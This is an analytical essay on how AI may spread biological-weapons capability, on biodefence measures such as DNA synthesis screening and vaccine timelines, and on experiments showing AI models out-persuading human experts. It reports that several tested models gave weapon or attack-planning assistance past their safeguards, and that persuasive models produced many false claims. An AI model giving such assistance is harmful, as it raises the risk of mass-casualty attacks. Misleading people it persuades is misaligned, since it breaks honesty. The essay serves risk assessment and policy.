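Many experts expect AI to spread the ability to do biological harm rather than concentrate it in one country. Fearon calls this the "democratization" of weapons of mass destruction and worries about it more than about a state that gets AGI first. He writes that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly infectious disease, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He is somewhat less worried about states, because they have populations to protect and rivals that can punish them.

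The relative costs of attack and defence support his concern. In 1991 American intelligence estimated that Iraq's biological weapons programme cost $100 million to $200 million. The United States then spent more than $250 million over six years vaccinating its soldiers against anthrax alone, and by January 2003 only 83,000 of 2.4 million service members, about 3.5%, had received the full course. Koblentz calls such comparisons crude but concludes that the offence–defence balance strongly favours the attacker. Cheap attacks help poor states and small groups more than they help a rich actor with a biological lead, which already has other ways to hurt people.

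Moulange thinks AI gives the most help to attackers of middling ability. A study he co-wrote in 2024 divided possible attackers into five types, from untrained individuals to highly capable groups such as state programmes. The study concluded that the Soviet Union could do terrible things in the 1980s without AI, and that untrained people would mostly fail even with it. Trained scientists and moderately capable groups had the most to gain.

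The reasoning resembles a teacher's choice of whom to coach for an exam. Suppose the same coaching raises a beginner's chance of passing from 1% to 2%, a middling student's from 38% to 62%, and a near-perfect student's from 98% to 99%. The middling student gains 24 percentage points and the other two gain one each. If the exam becomes harder, the students who were almost certain to pass become the middling ones and gain the most from coaching. Moulange accepts that the same is true in biology, and that for something no one has ever made, only a state or a leading laboratory might be close enough to success for AI to make a difference.

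AI could help weak actors catch up on old weapons and strong actors pursue new ones. Moulange is deeply worried about both. He notes that the US State Department accuses Russia, Iran and North Korea of pursuing biological weapons, and that its annual entry on North Korea has been getting longer. The department credits China with impressive biological capabilities but does not officially say it has an active weapons programme. These judgements rest on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

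He also disputes the claim that no one would want to use a weapon that might come back to infect them. He cites Jeff Alstott, an expert formerly at RAND, who told a Senate committee that classified records contain evidence of a desire to use biological weapons strategically. If that is right, fear of infecting their own side has restrained some governments less than the standard account suggests, though their plans might still have failed.

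### Failed attempts and false alarms

Terrorists have had far less success with these weapons than governments feared, according to a 2026 review by Peter Bergen, a journalist and historian of terrorism, for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy. Aum Shinrikyo had tens of thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and hundreds of millions of dollars. Its best-known attack, which used a chemical weapon on the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 13 people. Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and for a time ruled more people than live in New York City, but it produced only crude chemical weapons. When its predecessor in Iraq added chlorine to its bombs in 2006 and 2007, all the deaths came from the explosions rather than the gas, according to the CIA officer who led the effort to stop the attacks.

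Killing people is much easier without biological weapons. A gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. Ivins, one of the leading biological weapons researchers in the United States, killed five. Most people who want to commit mass murder have little reason to choose a difficult method that often fails.

Governments have also done great damage by overestimating the threat. After the 2001 attacks the American vice president, Dick Cheney, travelled with a full biohazard suit. The Bush administration then invaded Iraq, in part because it wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. According to Bergen, about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members died in the war and the fighting that followed. Mueller's warning about false beliefs therefore applies to biology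 as well as to AGI.

Despite this history, Bergen thinks AI may make a difference. Many terrorists have studied science or engineering, and some already use AI for practical help. A Cambridge researcher who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram found that they had used AI to plan attacks, though not with weapons of mass destruction. Moulange adds that Aum and al-Qaeda made basic mistakes that a current AI model could help someone avoid. Neither point shows that a group could now succeed. The laboratory trial described earlier, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage in completing a project, suggests that correcting a few mistakes often isn't enough. Trained groups might do better, but an experiment to settle this would be unethical.

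Bergen finds today's warnings more credible than those of 2002 because they come from AI companies rather than politicians. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned publicly that some AI systems now answer questions about technical laboratory procedures better than virologists with doctorates. These companies know their models better than anyone else. But they also advertise a model when they warn that it is dangerously capable, so the source of the warnings is a weak reason to believe them.

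### What developers have found

AI companies promise stronger safeguards once their models reach certain thresholds of biological ability. Moulange criticises the industry for focusing on whether a model could help a novice make a known weapon. He suspects companies chose this test partly because novices are cheap and easy to recruit for it. A company that focuses on novices could miss a larger effect on trained scientists.

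Anthropic has tested people with doctoral-level training as well. By Moulange's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them no clear benefit in early 2025, while Claude Opus 4 helped them quite a bit. With Claude Opus 4.5, released at the end of 2025, they came very close to the level the company had set in advance as critical. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and participants wrote plans rather than doing laboratory work.

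The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, in which Anthropic reports its safety tests, says that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Both are Anthropic's judgements of its own product, and no outside group appears to have confirmed either.

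Outsiders can more easily test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 models and reported in July 2026 that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available. About a third gave what it called "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. The Combating Terrorism Center published the results, which suggest that many developers' safeguards are weak. But a helpful answer is still far from a working weapon, and the study did not test how much progress anyone could make with such an answer.

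These findings could point towards concentration as well as spread, because a developer might share a model without safeguards only with its own government. The government's advantage would last until someone released a comparable model without effective safeguards. In cyber operations, freely available models came close to the leader in less than a year, and there is no obvious reason why this would take much longer in biology where the help consists of advice.

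### Why a threat held by many gives nobody control

If only one actor could devastate its rivals with a biological weapon, it might use that threat to extract concessions from them. If many actors could do so, conceding to one would be pointless, because any of the others could still attack. Everyone would be in more danger than before, and no actor would have control over the rest.

The danger grows quickly with the number of people who could carry out a biological attack. If each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1% with one person and about 39% with fifty. This assumes that they decide independently, but they might deter one another, as states do, or copy one another, as terrorists sometimes do. In 1993 a research office of the US Congress estimated that more than 100 countries had the ability to develop biological weapons. Only a small fraction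 of them seem to have tried, so ability alone is a poor guide to the number of likely attackers.

Moulange puts the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%, and says a panel of specialists convened by the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar figure. These are informed guesses, since such a pandemic has never happened. At a constant 1% to 2% a year, the chance over a decade would be about 10% to 18%, which would be a very serious risk to everyone, including the country with the best AI.

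Fearon concludes that the major powers are already each other's hostages, and that new ways to harm another country's population would add to this. He sees some hope in the situation because the United States and China both have reason to keep such weapons away from terrorists, as the United States and the Soviet Union once did with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because the same research produces medicines that governments want scientists everywhere to be able to develop.

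## Biological defence: how fast it can respond and who benefits

Most defences against a biological weapon are ordinary public health measures, because doctors treat the sick the same way whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. A government can keep dangerous genetic material from the wrong buyers, detect outbreaks early, clean the air in shared spaces, and develop, make and deliver medicines. AI speeds up some of the work at each stage, but the steps that stay slow limit how much that helps.

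### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Those that screen orders compare each one with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before shipping. Edward You, a former FBI agent, worked on the American government's voluntary 2010 screening guidance. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that officials wanted to know what people were ordering and what they intended to do with it, but did much less about the second question.

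AI can help screen orders for genetic sequences by predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does. It has more trouble judging customers, since one with bad intentions may look just like one with good ones. AI also makes screening harder, because better design tools can make the screening databases out of date. In October 2025 researchers reported a flaw that let some AI-redesigned sequences through in computer tests. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared, and argues that someone has to pay for such maintenance indefinitely.

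In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in calling for compulsory DNA synthesis screening in FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). On 5 November the White House partly met that call with a new policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Offenders can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers.

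*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (PolicySoup, 2026) lists the House bill, introduced on 31 August, as still in committee. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January.

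Supplier screening would still have gaps if it met its targets. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would both screen and pass those tests.

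ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that about 34% of the world's nucleic acid suppliers are in China and warns that one lax supplier can defeat the screening system for everyone. The United States and China therefore each benefit when the other's suppliers screen their orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States.

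### Noticing an outbreak

Screening does nothing about natural diseases, so a country also needs to notice outbreaks quickly. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes how slowly this happened with COVID-19. The first known case dates from 8 December 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) heard of the outbreak on 31 December. The United States declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, when it had found seven cases, and a national emergency on 13 March, when it had more than 1,600. About eight million people arrived from overseas between those two declarations.

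AI can look for odd patterns in hospital records or sewage samples faster than people can. It is especially useful with metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can reveal a germ that nobody was looking for. But somebody still has to collect the samples, and rural areas of the United States have poor coverage. The country also doesn't require federal, state and private laboratories to share data in compatible formats.

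False alarms are another problem. If a system checks 1,000 sites a day and wrongly raises the alarm at 1% of them, officials get ten false alarms a day and may soon stop responding. In early 2020, American officials received a real warning, but much of the delay came afterwards, while they decided what to do, and better detection would not have shortened that part.

### What ten days are worth

Early in an epidemic, cases tend to grow exponentially. If they start at N₀ and double every d days, the number after t days is

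$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

The American figures for early 2020 imply a doubling time of about 5.4 days, though some of that growth came from wider testing. In 100 days, one case becomes about a million if cases double every 5 days, but only about a thousand if they double every 10 days.

| Scenario | Doubling time | Vaccine ready | Cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 days | Day 100 | 1,049,000 |
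| Vaccine 10 days sooner | 5 days | Day 90 | 262,000 |
| Spread slightly slower | 5.6 days | Day 100 | 237,000 |
| Vaccine 50 days sooner | 5 days | Day 50 | 1,000 |
| Spread much slower | 10 days | Day 100 | 1,000 |

Having the vaccine 10 days sooner cuts cases by a factor of four when they double every 5 days, and by a factor of two when they double every 10 days. Detecting the outbreak 10 days sooner has the same effect if every later step also happens 10 days sooner.

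Only the ratio of the wait for a vaccine (t) to the doubling time (d) matters, so doubling d does as much good as halving t, and it may be far easier. Suppose each patient infects two others, five days later. If people cut transmission by 29%, each patient infects 1.41 others and the doubling time rises to 10 days. A cut of only 7%, kept up for the whole 100-day wait, is worth about as much as having the vaccine 10 days sooner. A cut of 50% stops the growth.

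The model holds only for the early weeks. With a doubling time of 5 days, it gives more cases than there are people on Earth after 165 days. Real epidemics slow down well before that because people recover with some immunity or start avoiding one another, and from then on each day saved makes less difference. Even after a vaccine is ready, the epidemic continues while people receive it and their bodies respond. The comparison also overstates the benefit of slowing the spread if the only way to do so is to close schools and workplaces, because few societies will put up with that for 100 days.

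### Masks, filters and germicidal light

Some ways of slowing an airborne disease work before anyone has identified it, so a country can have them in place before an outbreak starts. A good mask catches particles whatever germ they carry, filters clean the air in a room, and germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates microbes in the air.

If a mask stops half of what a sick person breathes out, and another stops half of what his neighbour breathes in, the neighbour inhales a quarter as much of the virus. Filters dilute the virus in a room's air. Suppose fresh air replaces the air in an office twice an hour, and a filter cleans as much air as four more replacements would. The amount of virus in the air then settles at about a third of its level without the filter, if the air mixes well. Infections won't fall in proportion, and someone sitting next to the patient benefits less than someone across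 the room. Still, the transmission model suggests that even modest reductions would help a lot if enough buildings had the equipment. Masks and filters would do little against diseases that spread through food, water or insects.

AI could help engineers find better filter materials or decide where to put the lamps. Electricians still have to install them, and landlords have to pay for them before there is an emergency. Equipping a whole country would probably take years, but the delay matters less for equipment that a government can install in advance.

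*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), an online essay, argues that AI will bring dangerous knowledge closer by speeding up biology in general, even if every model refuses to help with weapons. Governments would have less time to react to each new danger. One reader replied that this assumes AI will speed up research without speeding up the means of managing it. Another called for air filtering and sewage monitoring. The essay's argument is strongest against relying on vaccines, which need slow trials for each new disease, and much weaker against cleaning the air, which works even on undiscovered pathogens.

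### Where the time went in 2020

Scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the genetic sequence of their COVID-19 vaccine two days after China shared the virus's genome, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December 2020.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Days | Share of the total |
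|---|---|---|
| From the genome to the vaccine's design | 2 | 0.6% |
| From the design to the first volunteer | 63 | 18% |
| From the first volunteer to authorisation | 277 | 81% |

An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. In the model, where cases double every 5 days, saving two days reduces cases by about a quarter. Design took only two days partly because earlier work on related viruses had shown which protein to target. AI could help more by doing that kind of work for other virus families before an outbreak, or by choosing designs less likely to fail in trials.

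Clinical trials are hard to shorten. The Belfer Center notes that AI-discovered drugs still spend about as long in trials as other drugs do. In a vaccine trial, researchers must wait until enough unvaccinated volunteers catch the disease. If 15,000 volunteers receive a placebo and 1% of them fall ill each month, there are 150 cases after one month. If masks and clean air cut that rate to 0.25%, reaching 150 cases takes four months. Slowing the spread can therefore delay the vaccine, although far fewer people fall ill in the meantime.

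During COVID-19, developers saved time by overlapping the stages of testing and by starting production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* (King, 2024) lists these among the main reasons for the speed. Governments carried much of the financial risk. These were decisions about money and rules, and making them earlier would not have required better algorithms.

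The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 and G20 support, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days from the sequencing of the genome to approval, according to *Pandemic preparedness and response*. The paper also cites a model in which the chance of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 within ten years falls from 27.5% to 8.1% if countries roll out effective vaccines within 100 days. Such a rollout is a harder goal than the Mission's, which is to have vaccines ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture in that time.

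With preparation, a response can take less than 100 days when the disease is already known. During Rwanda's Marburg outbreak in 2024, according to *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing*, health workers began receiving an experimental vaccine within 10 days of the declaration because a candidate already existed. Treatments can also arrive quickly if doctors find a new use for an existing drug. *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19* reports that the first COVID-19 treatment reached patients about three months after the WHO declared an emergency.

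The world is not that well prepared for most threats. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concluded in January that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". AI was improving vaccine design and disease surveillance, but many drug candidates never got past the early stages, and funding had fallen most steeply for treatments.

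### Making and delivering the doses

By the end of 2021, regulators had authorised 32 COVID-19 vaccines. King finds that only five reached enough people in time to change the course of the pandemic. Those five saved an estimated 17 million lives in their first year. Their makers shared the ability to produce very large quantities quickly.

Novavax had a vaccine candidate in April 2020, about 12 weeks after Moderna. The vaccine proved 90% effective, but the WHO and European regulators did not authorise it until December 2021, a year after Moderna's authorisation in the United States. Novavax had sold its only factory in 2019, and the contractors it hired instead produced batches of uneven purity. At another company's plant in Maryland, contamination ruined 75 million doses of the Janssen vaccine.

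AI has begun to help with production. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds. The ingredient cost of making a standard protein fell by 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram. In another study, which the Belfer Center cites, AI-designed genetic instructions made cells produce up to 121 times as much protein as a benchmark did. If higher protein output let a vaccine work at half the dose, the same factory could protect twice as many people, but results in cells often don't carry over to patients.

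Software cannot quickly supply trained staff or spare factories. A shortage of skilled workers delayed some of Moderna's European deliveries even though the company had an experienced manufacturing partner. Pfizer's vaccine had to stay extremely cold, which made it hard to deliver in poor and rural areas. *Stability Preparedness* recommends developing vaccines that tolerate heat. AI might help design them, which would save time in delivery as well as development.

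### The proposals of 2026 and what followed

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior American officials, already had a list of 15 technologies it wanted the country to develop against biological threats. In July 2026 it added AI as the sixteenth. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for investment in these areas:

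- disease surveillance across human, animal, plant and environmental data
- AI-assisted tests and medicines
- tools for tracing where an outbreak or an AI-designed sequence came from
- secure testing of AI models before their release
- DNA screening that adapts to new designs

It also recommends that federal agencies have access to the most advanced commercial models. Developers could give agencies early access, as Anthropic did for software defenders with Project Glasswing. A head start of a few months would help biological defenders less than software defenders, because a vaccine takes much longer to test and deliver than a software patch.

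The Belfer Center puts more weight on regulation and physical capacity. It recommends screening for all buyers, licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, and government-licensed private auditors to check the safeguards on AI models. It also proposes nationwide monitoring of wastewater and air, and government-backed partnerships to secure mRNA vaccine factories that can expand production in an emergency. Its proposal for factories comes closest to addressing the bottleneck King describes.

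The November screening policy is the clearest result so far, though the Commission deserves little credit for it, because an executive order had already required the policy 15 months earlier. National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* describes bills introduced in Congress in September to protect biological data and drug manufacturing as critical infrastructure. One would require a plan from the Department of Homeland Security within 45 days. Planning costs much less than building factories, and the United States has recently cut funding for biological defence. In 2025 it closed both Project NextGen, a programme for new vaccines and treatments, and a network of antiviral research centres.

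### Who gains from a lead in defence

A country that recovers from an epidemic before its rival has a temporary advantage. If it loses 2% of a year's output and its rival loses 8%, it ends up stronger relative to its rival, and it might use the months when its rival is distracted. Being the only one protected could even tempt it to attack. But the rival keeps its weapons and laboratories, and it can rebuild its economy after the epidemic.

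No major power had a long monopoly on COVID-19 vaccines. China authorised its first vaccines for limited use in July 2020 and Russia followed in August, before either country had completed large trials. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* notes that developers in both countries reached the market at almost the same time as the multinational companies, and that China, Russia and India rapidly expanded production. Two of King's five most important vaccines were Chinese, so the United States could not have forced concessions from China by withholding Moderna's vaccine.

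Poorer countries had fewer vaccine suppliers to choose from, which gave those suppliers some influence. In March 2021 Paraguay's foreign ministry said that intermediaries had offered it Chinese vaccines if it broke off relations with Taiwan. It was unclear whether the intermediaries spoke for Beijing, and Paraguay kept its ties with Taiwan. Vaccine diplomacy can win favours, but a supplier loses much of its leverage once another offers doses.

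Export limits did more harm than such bargaining. India restricted exports of the AstraZeneca vaccine, and American rules giving domestic orders priority left an Indian company short of materials for the Janssen vaccine. Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for two doses each for roughly 70% of the world's population, but some countries received far fewer than others. King cites an estimate that vaccinating 40% of every country's population by then would have saved 600,000 more lives.

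Whoever controls the factories can withhold medicines, and that may not be the country with the best AI. American drug companies depend heavily on Chinese contractors for research and manufacturing and cannot replace them quickly, according to The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). The US government is trying to reduce that dependence. It was due to publish a list of Chinese biotechnology companies of concern by 18 December 2026. The Treasury has also proposed banning some American investment in Chinese biotechnology, including vaccines and manufacturing equipment, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*. China could respond by restricting supplies, and either country could leave the other short of medicines for a time.

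The owner of a vaccine design gives up much less by sharing it than by sharing doses, because any number of factories can use the same design, while each dose protects only one person. Governments are therefore most tempted to hoard in the first months, when doses are scarce. A leader also depends on information and samples from other countries. Moderna could start work in January 2020 because China had published the virus's genome. Countries that expect to receive no vaccines have less reason to hand over samples of new diseases. The WHO's Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, is meant to address this, but in January 2026 governments were still negotiating the part that would link access to samples with a share of the resulting medicines.

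Even a government that cares only about its own citizens has a reason to send its first vaccine doses abroad. If an outbreak in another country has 1,000 cases and doubles every 5 days, it will reach about a million cases in 50 days, and travellers will have carried the disease across borders. A small stock of vaccine might protect a country's own citizens best if health workers used it at the source of the outbreak, although the voters who paid for it might object to sending it abroad.

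## How persuasive AI systems are in experiments

Persuading people doesn't require a laboratory or factory, so a lead in persuasion could have effects much sooner than a lead in biology. Experiments already show that AI models change people's minds in text conversations more effectively than skilled humans do. To give one actor a decisive advantage, though, the best model would also have to persuade far better than the models available to that actor's rivals, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

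### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, have a conversation, and then rate it again. Researchers randomly assign each person to a persuasive conversation or to a control group that discusses something unrelated. If average agreement rises from 45 to 58 in the first group and from 45 to 46 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 12 points. Subtracting the control group's change removes changes that would have happened anyway, for example because people reconsider when they see a question twice.

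A 12-point effect is the average change in people's agreement with a statement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 12 points, or one person in five might have moved by 60 while the others didn't move. Some of those who moved may still disagree with the statement, but less strongly.

People can change their answer on a rating scale without giving anything up. Researchers sometimes ask people how they would vote, which is more relevant to political power but still only measures what they say. A stronger test is whether people donate money or sign a petition when given the chance. To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers question the same people again weeks or months later.

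### The contest with debaters and canvassers

Early AI systems were about as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns* cites a review of 121 experiments that found no overall difference between AI and humans in their effects on attitudes or actual behaviour.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against much stronger opponents. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They published their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. In the first three experiments, people in the UK discussed one of ten policy issues by text, usually for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and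 Grok 4.20, and were instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

To find strong human persuaders, the researchers first held a three-week tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI models. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten issues themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The best performers could win up to £1,000. For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

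| Persuaders | Number of people | Effect on attitudes | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best tournament players | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI was more persuasive than every human group. It persuaded 48% of the people who initially opposed its position, while the human groups persuaded 24% to 34%. No individual was reliably more persuasive than AI. In the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

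Debaters who returned for the second experiment were coached. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. The table compares the coached debaters with the AI models in the second experiment. On the same basis, the debaters had trailed the AI models by 6.0 points before coaching.

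### Speed and factual claims

The AI models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much this mattered by making some of the models write replies of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them. These models did no better than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a plausible range of 1.7 points either way.

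Slowing the models also cut the number of checkable factual claims they made, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is strong evidence that AI is more persuasive than humans because it supplies more material, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuade people. Someone who receives more claims might be more likely to see the one argument that matters to them, or might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

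The rules of the experiment also slowed the human persuaders. Nobody could copy and paste, a rule meant to stop the persuaders from using AI. The persuaders also could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might therefore come closer to matching the AI than the debaters did, and one who pasted in a chatbot's replies could presumably match it.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier and larger project, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, to test what makes some AI models more persuasive than others. They had 19 models argue about 707 issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. They tried eight sets of instructions based on theories of persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective told the model to provide facts and evidence, and produced an effect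 of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. On average, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

### What happens to the truth

When a model has to produce many factual claims quickly, a larger share of them are wrong. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the AI models' claims were accurate overall, but the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive methods would make about 22 claims per conversation and get 30% of them wrong.

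The false claims seem to be a by-product. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the project, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

In the contest with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied. An actor who doesn't care about accuracy therefore gains no extra persuasive power from lying, but it also loses little by being careless, at least until someone else checks the claims.

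Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots made more factual errors when they supported right-wing positions. According to Nature Asia (2025), this happened despite instructions to be truthful.

### Votes, petitions and donations

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could change support for candidates rather than policies. Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that supported one of the two main candidates. The table shows how many more people said they would vote for a candidate after talking with a model that supported that candidate than after talking with one that supported the opponent.

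| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

These differences add the effect of a conversation favouring one candidate to the effect of a conversation favouring the other, so a single conversation had a smaller effect. In the United States, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a pro-Harris conversation, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. Many close elections are decided by smaller margins, but nobody checked how the participants voted.

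The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, and the pro-Trump model moved Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional campaign advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Scientific American quotes Rand calling the American result "not a huge effect".

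Using facts also made these conversations more persuasive, though less consistently. In Canada, support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after an ordinary pro-Poilievre conversation, but by only 2.5 points when the model had to avoid facts and evidence. The same restriction made no clear difference to stated votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

Getting people to act is a different task from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in the UK to consider real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, give a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment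 and 19.7 in the second.

The models and methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, instructions to provide information about the issue were effective at changing attitudes but raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight methods, while a mixture of all the methods raised it by 23.7. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. AI may therefore help a campaign more in getting its supporters to turn out than in converting its opponents.

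In the fourth experiment of the 2026 contest, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give Save the Children some of a £1 bonus they had just received. The canvassers' company had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking to Claude.

The stakes were very low, though. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the canvassers £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23, and it raised 7 pence. Real canvassers usually ask people for a monthly donation from their own money. The experiment shows that AI can persuade people to give away small windfalls, but another experiment would be needed to show that it can persuade them to make monthly donations.

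### What remains after several months

In September 2026, the same researchers contacted everyone who had taken part in the contest with human experts. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 answered again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. People who had been asked for donations received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

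Earlier studies found that more of the effect remained because they followed up sooner. In the 2025 project, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the 2026 contest, about 14% remained after ten months. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, only about 0.01% would have remained by then. The two results come from different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts.

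A leader who wanted to keep a population's support would therefore have to talk to the same people repeatedly. Nobody has tested whether the effects of many conversations add up, or whether people get tired of them. Ten conversations might change someone's view substantially if each produced a lasting shift of two points, but the later ones might add almost nothing if they only repeated familiar arguments.

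### What paying people changes

The experiments probably overstate how much the same conversations would persuade people in ordinary life. The participants had chosen to take part, and in 2026 the researchers paid them about £12 an hour. A screening test excluded people who didn't engage properly. Outside a survey, many people would ignore a first message from a stranger who wanted to discuss housing policy, and those who replied would often do so while doing something else.

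Participants in the 2025 project could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but on average they stayed for seven, so payment doesn't fully explain why they kept talking. The small effect that lasted for months makes it unlikely that they were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

Paying participants for their attention raises the results of human persuaders too, so it distorts the comparison between humans and AI less than it distorts the absolute effects. But it may still favour AI, whose advantage depended on people reading its long messages. A distracted person might read a message of 54 words and skip one of 294. All the conversations were also in writing and between strangers. A friend, a doctor or a speaker in the same room might do much better against AI than a debater typing to a stranger.

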